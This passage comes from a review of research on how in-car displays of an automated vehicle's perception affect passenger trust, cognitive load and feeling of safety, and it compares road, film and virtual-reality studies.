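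### Road results compared with film results

Flohr's results on trust are close to those from film studies that showed the output of a real recognition network. Trust was 0.1 points lower with the boxes than with the plain video, compared with changes of +0.01 and -0.02 in the film studies. If each passenger's ratings of the two rides had a correlation of 0.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Flohr's result would run from about -0.5 to +0.3. A large gain is therefore unlikely, but one as big as the gain from showing the planned path in the 2023 film study is still possible.

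Kim and colleagues' finding on cognitive load agrees with the film studies. In one of these, a 2022 experiment by Colley and colleagues, predictions raised load but detection colours did not. None of the passenger experiments on the road tested predictions separately.

Studies in virtual reality have found larger effects. In clear weather, Lindemann and colleagues' full display raised the feeling of safety by 1.25 points on a 7-point scale, about a fifth of the range. Flohr's boxes raised it by 0.3 points on a 5-point scale, less than a tenth. The lack of motion in many simulators probably does not explain the whole difference, because Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) used virtual reality on a moving platform and still found that HUD information significantly increased trust and situation awareness.

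Events during the ride may matter more. Lindemann and colleagues included sudden hazards in rides of about three minutes, while Flohr's passengers took ordinary trips with a careful driver. Passengers who have not been startled need less reassurance. Lindemann and colleagues also designed their graphics for a highly reliable car, whereas Flohr's boxes were often late.

Kim and colleagues found that a display can raise trust on a real road too. Their graphics may have been more accurate than Flohr's or easier to see, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell. Researchers could measure the effect of the setting directly by recording each passenger's view during a real ride, with and without graphics, and showing the recordings to a second group at a desk. Both groups would see the same street and the same mistakes, but only the passengers would feel the car move and be at risk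 in a crash.
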